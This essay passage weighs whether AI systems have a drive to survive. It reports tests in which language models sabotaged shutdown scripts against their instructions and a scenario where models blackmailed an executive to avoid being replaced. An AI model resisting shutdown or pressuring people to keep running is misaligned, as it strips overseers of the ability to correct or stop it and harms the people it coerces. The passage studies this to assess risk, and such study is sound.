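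The argument applies only to some machines. A chess program would win more games if nobody ever unplugged it, but it doesn't try to prevent unplugging, because it considers only moves on the board and has no information about being a program. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems that do understand their own situation, because such systems will be more useful. Even a system that understands its situation has no reason to resist being shut down if its goal is to finish a calculation *unless someone tells it to stop*. Whether a system resists depends on its goals, how far ahead it plans and what information it has about itself. Where we can discover these facts about its present state, learning that it didn't evolve adds little.

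#### Imitating creatures that evolved

Language models didn't evolve, but they learn from the writing of people who did. That writing has many characters who plead for their lives, escape from prison or outwit the person sent to kill them. A model can learn from them how a threatened creature behaves, even if no process selects models for survival. An argument based only on who built the model leaves out this writing, which is also part of the model's origin.

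#### What happened in tests

In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models simple tasks and set up a script to shut them down before they finished. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the script, even when their instructions told them not to interfere with it. The frequency of sabotage depended on how clearly the instructions said this and how strongly they suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

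Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In their tests, the resistance disappeared when they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. We would expect this if the models were mainly trying to finish the task, but not if they had a strong survival drive.

Anthropic's experiments the same year are harder to explain that way. Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers often tried to blackmail him, and some did so even when the replacement would pursue the same goal, so protecting the goal can't be the whole explanation. But the scenario resembles a thriller, and a model that had learned how such plots continue might resort to blackmail without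 any drive to survive. The blackmail is therefore only weak evidence of such a drive, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

A model that blackmails an executive only because it is imitating a blackmailer still sends the email, so the mimicry argument is much less reassuring about what machines will do than about what they want. These results refute the prediction that machines wouldn't act to prevent their own shutdown because they hadn't evolved, but they leave open the narrower prediction that machines would lack a drive as stable as an animal's. Researchers could test the narrower prediction by threatening to shut down a model after it has finished its task, in a dull setting that resembles no familiar story, and seeing whether it still tries to stay switched on.
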